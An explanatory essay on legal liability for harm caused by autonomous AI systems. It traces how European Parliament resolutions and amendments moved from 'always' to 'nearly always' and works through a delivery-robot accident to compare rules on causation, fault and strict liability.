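# Whether some human can always be held responsible for what an autonomous AI system does

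## What the claim says and what would make it true

Autonomous AI systems now drive vehicles, carry parcels, trade shares and write software, and people decide fewer and fewer of the individual steps. When such a system injures someone, the victim bears the loss unless the law shifts it to somebody else. Much of the argument about who that should be depends on the claim that some human can answer for whatever an AI system does, because someone designed it, chose to use it or tampered with it.

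The claim has been especially influential in the European Union. In *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution asking the European Commission for new legislation, the European Parliament said that harm from AI systems is "nearly always" caused by people. It saw no need to give the systems legal personality, the status that lets a company hold rights, duties and assets in its own name. Bertolini (2020), a scholar of private law, had already made a stronger claim in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee. He wrote that it is "always theoretically possible to identify a human being" who might answer for the damage, though finding this person may take expensive and complicated litigation. *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* opposes the claim and argues that Parliament's reasoning contains three misunderstandings.

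If the claim is right, existing law needs little more than adjusting, because courts have long experience with people who make dangerous things or use them carelessly. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a second study for the same committee under the same title, imagines that someone invents a time machine overnight and it injures a user the next day. A judge could apply the ordinary rules on careless injury even though no statute covers time travel. If the claim is wrong, some victims will receive no compensation and nobody will be held responsible for the harm to them. The law will also deter less harm, because, as the European Parliament noted, the prospect of paying compensation gives people a reason to avoid causing harm, or at least to factor the cost of the risk into what they do.

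### The people behind a delivery robot

An AI system's value chain is all the people and firms that develop, supply, adapt, sell, deploy and maintain it. For example, a robot carrying groceries along the pavement might fail to stop at a crossing, knock a pedestrian over and break her wrist. At least six parties would have helped put the robot there.

| Party | What it did | What it could still control that evening |
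|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the vision model that recognises pedestrians | Nothing on that street |
| Robot maker | Built the body, cameras and brakes | Nothing, short of a recall |
| Software integrator | Connected the model to the motors and set the rules for braking | Software updates |
| Delivery firm | Sent the robot out to customers | Routes, hours, and the number of robots per supervisor |
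| Remote supervisor | Watched the robot from a control room | A stop button |
| Owner | Bought the robot and leased it to the delivery firm | Whether to go on leasing it |

Real chains can involve just as many people. On 26 October 2026 a delivery robot in Tallinn rolled onto a crossing against a red light, and a bus driver braked so hard that up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a database of incidents, describes a robot from the delivery company Bolt that another company, Starship Technologies, was operating. Starship said the robot misread the signal because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement, and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. That adds whoever put up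 the advertisement and whoever laid out the junction to the chain, neither of whom helped build the robot.

Autonomy, the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one, makes such cases harder than an accident with a shopping trolley. Casanovas and Noriega (2026), in *Governance of Artificial Agency and AI Value Chains*, start from a definition in a 2016 report for the US Department of Defense, under which autonomy results when someone delegates a decision to an entity authorised to act within set boundaries. A machine that follows fixed rules with no room for deviation is automated, whereas an autonomous one puts together possible courses of action and selects among them, as the robot does when it steers round a parked van or picks the moment to cross. Under the 2016 definition, no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense. Casanovas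 and Noriega also distinguish this capacity from moral and legal autonomy, which concern a person's ability to govern herself and reflect on her own motives. The robot can have a good deal of machine autonomy without having any moral or legal autonomy.

The definition partly supports the claim, because if autonomy comes from delegation, someone did the delegating. But that person may not have foreseen what the robot would do on that crossing or had any way to stop it.

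### Five questions about one accident

"A human is responsible" can mean at least five different things:

1. Did a human contribute to the harm?
2. Can anyone trace that human?
3. Is someone liable, that is, under a legal duty to compensate the victim?
4. Was anyone really supervising the system?
5. Does anyone deserve blame?

Some human has almost always contributed to what an autonomous AI system does. Bertolini argued in 2020 that a human always answers for having designed the system that way, used it in those circumstances, or modified it. This includes a machine that rewrites its own behaviour, because a designer could have ruled that out and chosen a form of learning that allows monitoring, testing and fresh certification. Someone who benefits from using the machine should also bear the consequences. The argument is persuasive about contribution, but contribution alone is too common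 to settle who is responsible. A steelworker contributes to every car crash, and the other four questions cover the differences between the steelworker and a drunk driver.

Tracing involves finding out both who was involved and whose work caused the harm, two tasks that are easy to confuse. The pedestrian can read the delivery firm's name off the robot's lid. But in the two weeks before the accident, the developer may have updated the vision model, the integrator may have made the brakes less sensitive so that robots would no longer stop for plastic bags, and the maker may have switched cameras. Any of these changes could explain the failure, and the robot's logs may not show which one did. The European Parliament accepted that the opacity of some systems could make it extremely expensive, or impossible, to establish who controlled the risk or which code, input or data caused the damage.

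Accounts of the Tallinn collision differ even on basic facts. Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, reported that the robot left the scene before the police arrived. According to The Machine Record, Starship replied that its telemetry placed the robot at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes. The telemetry may well be accurate, but it comes from Starship itself.

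Liability depends on which rule applies. Fault-based liability requires proof, or a legal presumption, that the defendant acted carelessly or intentionally. Strict liability does not depend on fault, and many European countries impose it for cars, hazardous activities and animals. Under a fault rule, the pedestrian would have to show, for example, that the integrator was careless about the brakes. If the integrator produces test results that the court finds adequate, she pays for her own treatment. Under a strict rule aimed at the delivery firm, the firm pays even if no one ever learns what went wrong, so someone can be liable even when the failure cannot be traced to anyone.

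The two kinds of rule also serve different purposes. In the 2025 study, Bertolini ties fault-based rules to individual blame, and strict rules to the idea that those who profit from a risky technology should bear its costs. Legislators can combine the two. Mozilla (2025) proposed a baseline of fault-based liability shared along the AI value chain, with easier proof for claimants and stricter rules in some cases.

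The delivery firm in the example employs someone to supervise the robot, but that person may not be able to prevent an accident. Suppose the supervisor had twenty robots to watch, and the alert reached the screen a second and a half before the impact. The firm could truthfully tell a court that a human was overseeing the robot, even though no human could have stopped it. Under a strict rule, this doesn't affect whether the firm pays, but it matters a great deal to whether anyone should blame the supervisor.

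That leaves blame, or moral responsibility, which depends on what a person knew, what she could control and how she acted. Bertolini pointed out in 2020 that the robot did not choose to act in a morally relevant sense and does not fear punishment, so switching it off or scrapping it would hurt only the owner. Only people, then, could be to blame. But the integrator tested carefully, the supervisor had no time, and the delivery firm may have followed the maker's instructions exactly. Philosophers call a case in which nobody meets the conditions for blame a responsibility gap. The 2020 study describes the gap as "at most a misperception", but its reasons mainly concern whom a court may fairly order to pay.

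The answers can also be reversed. Suppose a stranger hacks the robot's software and deliberately drives it into the pedestrian. The stranger contributed to the harm, plainly deserves blame, and is liable under the most ordinary fault rule in Europe. But if the police never find the stranger, that liability brings the pedestrian no compensation. The European Parliament considered existing fault-based law adequate against hackers in most cases, but noted possible exceptions when the hacker cannot be traced or has no money.

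### When the "human" is a company

Lawyers distinguish natural persons, meaning human beings, from legal persons such as companies. Debates about AI often switch between the two. The "operator" whom the European Parliament wanted to make liable could be either. Of the six parties involved with the delivery robot, only the remote supervisor is certain to be a human being.

Victims also tend to look for a company to hold responsible. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that a woman is suing Starship Technologies, alleging that one of its robots knocked her down in 2023 while she was working as a parking attendant at a university garage. Cortright's *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (2026) also mentions a New Jersey cyclist who plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company over an alleged collision with a robot.

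Read literally, the claim that some *human* can always be held responsible is stronger than its defenders usually need. They usually need only the claim that some human or company can always be made to pay. Being able to make a company pay is mostly good for the pedestrian, because a company is likely to have an address, insurance and more money than the person in its control room, and it does not disappear when an employee leaves.

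Companies also raise a difficulty because shareholders normally risk only what they have invested. In the 2020 study, Bertolini observed that corporations often set up a separate company for a new line of business, such as a new robot, which shields the rest of the group. If the delivery firm has only a bank overdraft and forty leased robots, a judgment against it may be worth very little. Courts can sometimes hold the people who control a company liable, which is known as piercing the corporate veil, but they generally require evidence of fraud or abuse.

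Assigning blame is harder than securing compensation. A company can owe damages without any individual in it having done wrong, and even when someone did, outsiders may never learn who. This was true long before AI. Bertolini describes how legal systems came to impose criminal penalties on corporations partly because layered management and divided duties made individual offenders so hard to identify. The precedent supports the claim in one respect, since it shows that a legal system can function without finding the guilty individual every time, but the system does this by no longer requiring that a human be held responsible.

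Accepting a company as the "responsible human" also weakens one argument against legal personality for AI systems. A company is an artificial person, and nobody thinks it has a conscience, so anyone who accepts it in that role cannot reject an AI system as a legal person just because the system is not human. The objection has to be practical. Bertolini makes a practical objection in the 2025 study, arguing that strict liability and insurance appear to work better for existing and reasonably foreseeable technology.

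### Whether someone is there, and whether the law should name someone

The claim comes in two forms, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The descriptive form is that whenever an AI system causes harm, some person's conduct lies behind it. The normative form is that the law should always hold somebody responsible for the harm. The European Parliament held both. In its resolution, it said that people are nearly always involved, acknowledged that their input may be impossible to trace, and proposed making those along the value chain liable anyway. The attached draft law justifies this without relying on tracing, on the grounds that whoever creates or maintains a risk for the public should either reduce that risk beforehand or compensate for it afterwards.

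Neither form of the claim entails the other. Someone can agree that the model developer contributed to the pedestrian's broken wrist and still doubt that it should pay for every accident involving a robot it has never seen. Legislators can also make car owners pay for accidents that were nobody's fault, and many have. An accident with no culpable or traceable human behind it therefore counts against some descriptive versions of the claim, but not against the normative one. It may even strengthen the case for a strict rule, since a fault rule would leave the victim with nothing.

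The normative form is unjust if the person the law holds responsible had no real influence over the risk and no share in the profit. The remote supervisor is the obvious candidate, as the easiest individual to name and probably the poorest of the six. The normative form can also fail for a factual reason, because a legal duty needs somebody to bear it. A rule that the delivery firm always pays doesn't help the pedestrian if the firm has closed and left no assets or insurance. A public or industry fund would then have to compensate her, and it could do so in full without anyone having found a responsible human or company.

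## How the claim developed in European Parliament documents

In February 2017 the European Parliament doubted that a person harmed by an autonomous robot could determine under ordinary law who owed them compensation. By October 2020 it wrote that such harm nearly always results from someone's actions. The drafts and amendments show how its position changed, and often which member proposed a particular phrase.

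Both documents are resolutions under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows Parliament to ask the European Commission for a legislative proposal. Neither binds a court. Each opens with recitals, the "whereas" clauses that give reasons, and sets out Parliament's position in numbered paragraphs. The 2020 resolution also has an annex, which has its own recitals and contains the law Parliament wanted.

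### The 2017 resolution on robots

The European Parliament adopted its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* on 16 February 2017 by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The resolution defines a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world, independently of external control or influence. The definition that Casanovas and Noriega use begins with somebody delegating a decision. Parliament's includes no such person, so it leaves open who, if anyone, is responsible for what the robot does.

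The recitals on liability build on this definition. Parliament wrote that the more autonomous robots become, the less they can be seen as "simple tools in the hands of other actors" such as the manufacturer, owner or user. Existing rules cover cases where the harm can be traced to a specific human who could have foreseen and avoided it. Once a robot can take autonomous decisions, the traditional rules "will not suffice", because they would not identify who has to pay compensation.

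That conclusion is too strong, because the same resolution acknowledged that manufacturers, operators, owners and users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. It also noted that strict liability requires proof only that damage occurred and that the robot's harmful functioning caused it. The pedestrian in the delivery-robot example could prove both. Parliament's argument was stronger for product liability law. Under the 1985 directive then in force, an injured person also had to prove that the product was defective, and it isn't obvious that a robot has a defect if it learns from its own experience and does something nobody foresaw.

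In paragraph 56, Parliament said that a human, and not the robot, had to bear the responsibility for now. This provisional rule assigns responsibility for harm without claiming that a human caused every accident. Three paragraphs later, Parliament asked the Commission to consider, as one long-term option, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. It also treated the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as rules for designers, producers and operators, reasoning that the laws cannot be converted into machine code.

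Paragraph 56 also proposes dividing liability in proportion to the instructions each party gave the robot and to the robot's degree of autonomy. The trainer's responsibility should increase, rather than decrease, with the robot's capacity to learn or act autonomously and with the length of its training.

The formula is hard to apply because measuring by instructions and measuring by autonomy tend to give opposite results. A very autonomous robot needs few instructions, so its trainer's share is small by the first measure and large by the second. Parliament added that skills a robot gained through training should not be confused with skills it taught itself. If the delivery robot's vision model learned to ignore plastic bags from labelled photographs, that points to the developer, but the paragraph doesn't settle who is responsible if the robot learned this from months on the pavement.

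A more basic limitation is that the formula applies only "once the parties bearing the ultimate responsibility have been identified", so it divides liability among people who have already been traced. For cases where tracing is too complicated, Parliament suggested compulsory insurance. It said that car insurance covers human acts and failures, whereas insurance for robots should take into account "all potential responsibilities in the chain". In 2017, Parliament had therefore already raised the idea that a whole chain of people might answer for a robot, although as a matter of insurance.

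### From "always" to "nearly always"

Parliament returned to the subject in 2020, this time covering AI systems in general. The 2017 resolution had described smart robots as having at least some physical form, while the new texts covered activities, devices and processes that were "physical or virtual". Axel Voss of the centre-right European People's Party group was the rapporteur, the member who writes a committee's draft, and his draft for the legal affairs committee is dated 4 May 2020.

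Voss's draft opens with a list of documents that members should take into account. They include the 2017 resolution, an October 2016 study on civil law rules in robotics for the same committee, and the November 2019 report of the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. The final resolution lists all of these and adds an assessment by Parliament's research service. The lists show which documents were available to members, but not which document each of their phrases came from.

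In paragraph 6 of the draft, Voss addressed three of the five questions in a single sentence: contribution, tracing and liability. He wrote that whatever AI systems do is "always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems". He conceded that opacity and autonomy could make it very difficult or even impossible to trace a harmful action to specific human input or a design decision. He proposed to get round this obstacle to liability by making those who create, maintain or control the risk accountable.

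If the claim is only that some human "always" contributed to what an AI system does, it is close to a truism, much like saying that a steelworker contributes to every car crash. It holds even if one AI system builds another, because somebody built the earlier one. Voss's wording is easy to defend because the "someone" need have done very little.

Members then tabled 430 amendments in the legal affairs committee, according to Parltrack, a website that tracks Parliament's files. Five of them, numbers 64 to 68, concerned paragraph 6. Only amendment 68, listed in Parltrack's *23 Amendments of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI related to 2020/2014(INL)*, would have changed the word "always", replacing it with "overwhelmingly". Złotowski was a shadow rapporteur, a member who monitors another political group's report, for the European Conservatives and Reformists.

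The other amendments to the paragraph kept the word "always" and changed the text around it. Amendment 64, by the Socialists and Democrats' shadow rapporteur, is in Parltrack's *Activities of Evelyne GEBHARDT related to 2020/2014(INL)*. Amendment 65 is in Parltrack's *81 Amendments of Javier NART related to 2020/2014(INL)*, and amendment 67, by the Greens' shadow rapporteur, is in Parltrack's *Activities of Sergey LAGODINSKY related to 2020/2014(INL)*. Amendment 66 added "connectivity" to the reasons why tracing may fail, and the final text includes that word.

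| Member | "Always" | Other change to paragraph 6 | What became of it in the adopted paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebhardt | Kept | Victims may find it impossible to prove causation | Absent |
| Nart | Kept | It is "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems" | Adopted word for word |
| Lagodinsky | Kept | Auditable systems can make tracing possible | Absent |
| Złotowski | "Overwhelmingly" | None | Parliament chose "nearly always" |

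None of the five amendments contains the words "nearly always". The phrase probably dates from the negotiations that followed. Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs adopts draft reports on artificial intelligence* records that the committee approved compromise amendments, which political groups agree on to replace competing proposals, a few days before it adopted the report. The phrase is closer to Złotowski's wording than to Voss's, but the amendments don't show who suggested it or why.

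Parliament adopted the resolution on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to its summary. About nine in ten of those voting supported it, compared with about two in three in 2017. Each vote was on the whole resolution, so the totals don't measure support for any one sentence.

The change from "always" to "nearly always" in what was now paragraph 7 turned a universal statement into a claim about frequency. A single counterexample would no longer refute the claim, but it now needed evidence that exceptions were rare. The paragraph gives no figure and no example of an exception, so it is unclear whether Parliament had a particular kind of accident in mind or simply wanted a safer word.

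The softer wording also weakens the argument against legal personality. Voss had already proposed stating in the annex that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. Nart's amendment moved the subject into the main text and tied it to the claim about humans: because harm is always the result of what someone did, Parliament notes "in this respect" that legal personality is unnecessary. The adopted paragraph keeps "in this respect", but its premise is now that harm is nearly always the result of someone's conduct, which does not cover the cases where there might be no such person. Parliament could still reject legal personality on the separate ground, stated at the end of the paragraph, that the law can assign liability without tracing anyone.

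Złotowski's amendments show more clearly than the final text that a member could doubt that human conduct explains every harm and still insist that the law attribute every harm to someone. He weakened "always", but in amendment 98 he called legal personality "neither necessary nor desirable", since damage "can and should be attributed to the responsible producer or deployer". Parliament adopted Nart's milder position that legal personality is not necessary, and left out Złotowski's judgement that it is not desirable.

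Some members of the transport committee proposed different wording. One amendment that Parltrack lists under the committee says that liability "should always lie with natural and legal persons", whatever the level of automation. Another goes further and says that "ultimately a natural person must be responsible" for the algorithm that guides a highly automated vehicle's ethical decisions. A carmaker could be the responsible party under the first amendment, but the second would require naming a person within the company. Neither phrase appears in the paragraphs that Parliament adopted, under which the responsible party could be a person or a company.

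### The whole value chain

Voss had proposed making "the persons who create, maintain or control the risk" accountable. The European Parliament changed this to "the different persons in the whole value chain" who do so, and replaced "accountable" with "liable". None of the four members in the table had proposed the value chain wording.

"Liable" is more definite than "accountable". A company can be accountable if it only has to explain itself to a regulator, but a liable company owes the victim money. The reference to the value chain makes explicit that several parties may be liable at once. For the delivery robot, these would plausibly include the model developer, the robot maker, the integrator and the delivery firm. A literal reading would also include the remote supervisor, because her stop button gives her some control over the risk. But Parliament defined the operator who uses a system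 as someone who both controls the risk and benefits from the operation, which fits the delivery firm much better than the supervisor it employs.

Parliament also changed its view of what autonomy implies. In 2017 it treated growing autonomy as a reason to doubt that the ordinary rules would hold a human responsible, but in the 2020 annex it treated it as a reason to pay more attention to whoever maintains the software. According to recital 10, whoever shapes a system's algorithms, for instance by regularly updating them, has more influence as the system becomes more advanced and acts more on its own. The idea comes from amendment 198 in Parltrack's list for Nart, which compares this influence with that of someone "just starting the system".

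The recital also says that the backend operator, the party that continuously supports a system, could have more control over the risks than the frontend operator who decides to use it. Gebhardt proposed stronger wording in amendment 77, which would have described the backend operator as "holding the actual control", without the "could".

Parliament also adopted a new account of how automated decisions are made. In the 2017 definition, the robot acts independently of outside control. In the 2020 resolution, a user "initially delegates a decision, partly or completely" to an entity, which then acts on the user's behalf. This passage, which was not in Voss's draft annex, puts a human at the beginning of every automated decision by definition. That makes it easier to accept the claim that someone is nearly always involved, without adding any evidence for it.

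In the 2025 study, Bertolini subtitles his history of European technology regulation "a great reversal", and the phrase describes these two resolutions' views on autonomy well. The later view is persuasive for a delivery robot whose maker sends it new software every week, because the maker can change how all its robots in a city behave overnight. It is less persuasive for a model that somebody published and then abandoned. Parliament defined a backend operator as someone who supports the system "on a continuous basis", so an abandoned system has none.

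### Tracing may be impossible, yet it should "always be clear"

Parliament softened its claim about human involvement while acknowledging more ways that tracing can fail. Voss's draft already warned about opacity but mentioned only code and input as possible causes of the harm. Lagodinsky's amendment 26 added data. This matters for the delivery robot because the cause might be a shortage of night-time photographs in the training set rather than any line of code, and whoever took the photographs may work for none of the six parties.

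Amendment 25, in Parltrack's *23 Amendments of Daniel BUDA related to 2020/2014(INL)*, added that the difficulty could obscure the relationship between an injury and the behaviour that caused it, "with the result that victims might not receive adequate compensation". Parliament adopted both additions in recital H of the resolution, Buda's with only small changes. It also restricted the recital to "certain" AI systems, as amendment 27 in Nart's list had proposed.

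Lagodinsky's amendment 67 kept "always" but replaced the statement that tracing may be impossible. The new text said that systems designed to be auditable, and open to a human operator's intervention at any time, can make it possible to trace harmful actions back to human input or design decisions. His amendment 26 called for transparency and information duties to prevent untraceable cases. On this approach, if nobody can work out why the delivery robot failed to stop, the maker has done wrong by building a robot that nobody can investigate. This is more demanding than Voss's draft and in some ways more attractive, because it gives makers a reason to keep good logs. But it does little for someone injured by a system already on the street, or by one whose maker ignored the duty.

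The European Parliament asked for better tracing elsewhere, though it did not adopt this approach in paragraph 7. In paragraph 13 it called for better product traceability "in order to better identify those involved in the different stages". An amendment to a committee opinion had used almost the same words but also recommended using blockchain for this purpose, which Parliament left out. In paragraph 18 it asked the Commission to assess how investigators could obtain the data that high-risk systems record, and how to make those data easier to trace and audit.

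Recital 8 of the annex appears to contradict all this. It begins with "Nevertheless" and states that "it should always be clear" that whoever creates, maintains, controls or interferes with an AI system is accountable for the harm it causes. The "Nevertheless" refers to Recital 7, which describes how an operator might argue that the system acted autonomously and was therefore outside the operator's control. Recital 7 also warns that a victim may be unable to prove the fault of the producer, the operator or an interfering third party, and may receive no compensation.

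The contradiction disappears if recital 8 is an instruction to legislators and recital H is a description of accidents. In that case, "clear" refers only to the rule. The list of accountable people also includes anyone who interferes with a system, so the rule can make a hacker clearly accountable even when nobody knows who the hacker is.

Voss had written the first sentence of recital 8, and Lagodinsky strengthened the reason behind it. The draft said that a person who creates a risk for the public is accountable if the risk materialises. Lagodinsky's amendment 187, which Parliament adopted, added that this person should therefore minimise the risk beforehand or compensate for it afterwards. With this addition, the robot maker's duty begins before any accident, when there is no harm to trace.

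Members disagreed about how much new law would be needed. Voss thought that specific adjustments and "very few new provisions" would be enough. In amendment 190, Złotowski said that such adjustments would not be enough and that the emergence of AI systems created a need to revise the liability rules. Nart's list contains a middle position, "well-assessed and targeted new provisions". Parliament adopted this wording, with "well-assessed" misprinted as "well-accessed", and kept Voss's statement that a complete revision was unnecessary.

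### Why "legal gaps" mislead

Bertolini's 2020 claim that a human is always theoretically identifiable is stronger than Parliament's "nearly always" of the same year. Bertolini's claim is also about identifying a person, while Parliament's is about whether a person contributed. The two are compatible because Bertolini wrote "theoretically" and Parliament located the difficulty "in practice". A court with unlimited time and money might find the engineer who changed the braking threshold, but the pedestrian with the broken wrist has limited time and money to pursue a claim.

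By 2025 Bertolini had turned to how people argue about the subject, particularly the idea of a legal gap. Parliament's 2017 resolution expresses that idea when it warns that traditional rules will not suffice once robots take autonomous decisions. Bertolini thinks arguments about gaps mislead on both sides. He uses the example of a time machine to illustrate that a new technology doesn't create a gap merely because no statute mentions it.

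The law may still need to change, because a judge who applies an existing rule may dismiss the claim and leave the victim with nothing. If the user of the time machine had to prove carelessness in a technology that only its inventor understood, she would probably lose even though there was no gap in the law. The important questions are who bears the loss under existing rules and whether that result is acceptable. On this view, Parliament was wrong in 2017 to suggest that existing law would not cover such cases, but it had good reason in 2020 to worry that victims would go uncompensated under rules it called "well-functioning".

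According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*, Bertolini found that neither the revised Product Liability Directive nor the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed and later withdrew, deals adequately with the risks of high-risk AI systems.

Bertolini's study instead proposes strict liability for those systems, with a single operator responsible. Voss had referred in 2020 to an unspecified "someone", and Parliament had extended liability to the different persons in the whole value chain. Under a single-operator rule, a pedestrian injured by a robot would have to identify only one liable party, and the companies behind the robot could dispute among themselves whose update was to blame.

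## Tracing harm back to a person, and where the trace fails

A single-operator rule would spare the pedestrian most of the investigation that ordinary fault-based law requires of her. Under fault-based law, she must prove that she suffered damage the law compensates, that somebody acted carelessly, that the carelessness caused the damage, and that the defendant is the one who was careless. If she can't prove all four, she gets nothing.

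The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies reported to the European Commission in 2019 that existing law gives victims of AI systems at least basic protection but may leave some of them with little or no compensation (*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*). One reason it gave is that the rules are very old and mostly assume that a human does the harm and that it has a single cause.

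### What the victim has to prove

Someone with a broken wrist can easily prove damage, because every European legal system compensates bodily injury. But when a self-learning algorithm causes losses on a financial market, the victims often recover nothing, because some countries protect purely financial interests only under extra conditions, such as a contract between the parties. Countries also disagree about whether destroying someone's data counts as damage to property.

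Opacity can also prevent a victim from noticing the harm. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes hiring software that combines the work of data vendors, model developers, platform providers and employers. An applicant whom such software wrongly ranks last may get the same rejection as other unsuccessful applicants, and so have no reason to consult a lawyer.

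To prove carelessness, the victim must establish what a careful person would have done and show that the defendant did less. The Expert Group thought this would be difficult for new technologies because there are no well-established models of how they should work. If a system keeps learning after its release, the developer can argue that the system met the state of the art at launch and that the developer isn't responsible for its later behaviour. Novelli (2022), in *Legal personhood for the integration of AI systems in the social context*, gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its programmers knew how the network worked and what data it had trained on, but at several points they could not predict its next move.

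People can be careless even when they can't predict exactly what harm will follow. Someone who lets a nervous dog off the lead in a playground is careless, even though they can't predict which child it will bite. The Expert Group asked whether releasing a system, or using it in a particular place, might itself be careless. In one of its illustrations, a retailer keeps sending out delivery drones during a storm that everyone could see coming, and one falls on a passer-by. The retailer's carelessness is clear without examining the drone's software. The pedestrian is in a worse position, because the robot in her case was out on an ordinary evening and any carelessness probably lies in the engineering.

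Causation is usually even harder to prove. The Expert Group compared two smoke detectors that fail to go off. One has bad wiring, which is visible. The other has an error in its firmware, the software built into the device, and finding it takes a careful analysis of the code and its fit with the hardware. If the software has learned from data it collected in use, the analysis becomes more expensive. The victim has to pay for it without knowing whether she will win, which may stop her from suing even where the losing side would eventually have to reimburse the winner.

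Bad code may have been in the system from the start or arrived with an update, possibly from a company other than the original producer, and the victim needs to know which to sue the right company. The user may also have neglected to install an update that would have prevented the accident. Outside data can be wrong, or the system can misread correct data. Novelli quotes a warning by Zech, another writer on liability, that with so many connected systems, a distant contributor who supplied faulty data may escape detection. If the law then makes only the nearest party pay, the distant one has less reason to be careful.

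Connected systems can cause harm even when no single component is defective. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points to risks that arise when several suppliers' technologies interact, and to suppliers withholding what they know about risks, most likely for commercial reasons. Suppose the robot's vision model reports how confident it is that an object is a person, and the integrator's software brakes whenever the figure is above 0.7. The developer then releases an update with a more cautious scale, on which the old 0.8 becomes 0.6. Both companies test their own part and find nothing wrong, but the robot no longer brakes for some pedestrians.

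Causation is fairly simple in this case. The robot would have stopped if the developer had kept the old scale or the integrator had lowered the threshold, so each company's conduct passes the legal "but for" test. Carelessness is harder to establish, because it is unclear whose job it was to test the combination.

### Four possible causes and €100,000

Suppose that the pedestrian's losses come to €100,000 and that investigators have established that exactly one of four careless acts was the cause, so a human cause is certain. There is a 40 percent chance that it was the developer's update to the vision model, 30 percent that it was the integrator's change to the brakes, 20 percent that it was the maker's new camera, and 10 percent that it was the delivery firm's overloading of the robot.

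In common-law countries such as Ireland, a claimant has to show that her account is more than 50 percent likely to be true. She sues the developer and loses, because there is a 60 percent chance that someone else caused the accident. Her claims against the other three fail by wider margins, and she receives nothing. Most civil-law systems, which include nearly all of continental Europe, traditionally require near certainty or at least a high probability. Under that standard, she might lose even if there were a 70 percent chance that the developer caused the accident.

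The result is also very sensitive to small changes in the developer's share. At 51 percent, the developer would owe the whole €100,000 in Ireland, despite a 49 percent chance that its update had nothing to do with the accident. At 40 percent it owes nothing, so over a hundred such accidents it would pay none of the €4 million cost of the roughly forty that its updates caused.

Lawyers call it alternative causation when one of several acts caused the harm and nobody can prove which. According to the Expert Group, some European legal systems then hold nobody liable, while the majority hold all the parties liable together, so the victim can collect the full sum from any of them. A newer approach makes each party pay according to the probability that it caused the harm. The Principles of European Tort Law, a set of model rules, take this approach and typically divide the loss equally when nobody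 can determine the probabilities.

| Rule | Developer (40%) | Integrator (30%) | Maker (20%) | Delivery firm (10%) | Pedestrian can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof above 50% | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Shares by probability | €40,000 | €30,000 | €20,000 | €10,000 | €100,000 |
| Equal shares | €25,000 | €25,000 | €25,000 | €25,000 | €100,000 |
| All liable together | Up to €100,000 | Up to €100,000 | Up to €100,000 | Up to €100,000 | €100,000 |

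The advantage of splitting damages by probability is that over a hundred accidents the developer pays €40,000 each time, or €4 million in total, which equals the damage its updates caused. But the pedestrian has to collect from four companies and bears the risk that one is bankrupt. If the integrator has closed, she gets €70,000. The percentages can also be hard to justify, because an engineer who can say "probably the update" may have no good basis for saying 40 percent rather than 30.

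Bertolini argues in the 2025 study that alternative causation describes relatively few AI accidents. In the textbook case, two hunters fire in the same direction at the same moment, one bullet hits a third hunter, and nobody can tell whose gun it came from. He compares accidents involving AI systems to a case where the victim might have been shot, attacked by a wolf or struck by a falling branch. In his example, a man with an AI-controlled bionic prosthesis drives off the road and dies. The man may have made a driving error or missed a maintenance appointment, the prosthesis may have misread his nerve signals, or a technician may have serviced it badly. Some of these causes could also have combined.

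Bertolini concludes that making all the parties liable together doesn't solve the problem, because some of them may not be liable at all. This goes a little too far, since one of the two hunters also hit nobody, and most European legal systems would still make him pay. But the hunters differ from the parties in most AI accidents in that both were careless and nobody else could have fired the shot. Both conditions are assumed in the four-company example. A real investigation might find that the maker chose its new camera with perfect care, or that a loose roof tile was another possible cause.

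Courts can help a claimant who cannot prove every link. In *Byrne v Boadle*, an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell out of a warehouse onto a pedestrian. He did not have to prove that anyone had been careless, because barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless someone inside has made a mistake, and the flour dealer was in full control of the warehouse. The pedestrian in the delivery robot case can argue that someone probably made a mistake, but not that any one company was in full control, because four companies each controlled part of the robot.

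The Expert Group proposed a way to handle split control and illustrated it with an accident involving a delivery robot. The robot may have been defective from the start, the retailer may have missed an update, an employee may have overloaded it, a hacker may have manipulated it, or teenagers may have jumped on it. The court would add up the probabilities of all the causes attributable to the retailer. If the total were significantly higher than the total for all other causes, the retailer would have to prove that none of the causes attributable to it led to the accident.

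Adding the shares together matters to the pedestrian. If one company trained the vision model and built the robot, it would account for 60 percent and would probably have to clear itself. Separate companies at 40 and 20 percent would not have to, so the rule would reward a manufacturer for splitting in two. The Expert Group saw a similar danger in digital products generally, warning that providers might divide them into artificially separate components and so obscure what caused the harm. It therefore wanted closely cooperating suppliers to be held liable together.

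### The problem of many hands

These calculations assume that the pedestrian knows who the four companies are. *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* argues that she usually would not. An AI product will most likely reach its end user through complicated agreements, often across borders, between many developers, deployers and users. Without expensive legal and technical experts, she would find it extremely difficult to identify the "someone" on whom Parliament relies. The article proposes giving the AI system itself legal personality, so that she would have one identifiable opponent.

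The article offers this as a prediction, but research on how organisations work gives it a good deal of support. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the general difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual solutions, which are to hold either the person at the top or the whole group responsible. He preferred to ask what each official caused and whether the official acted willingly.

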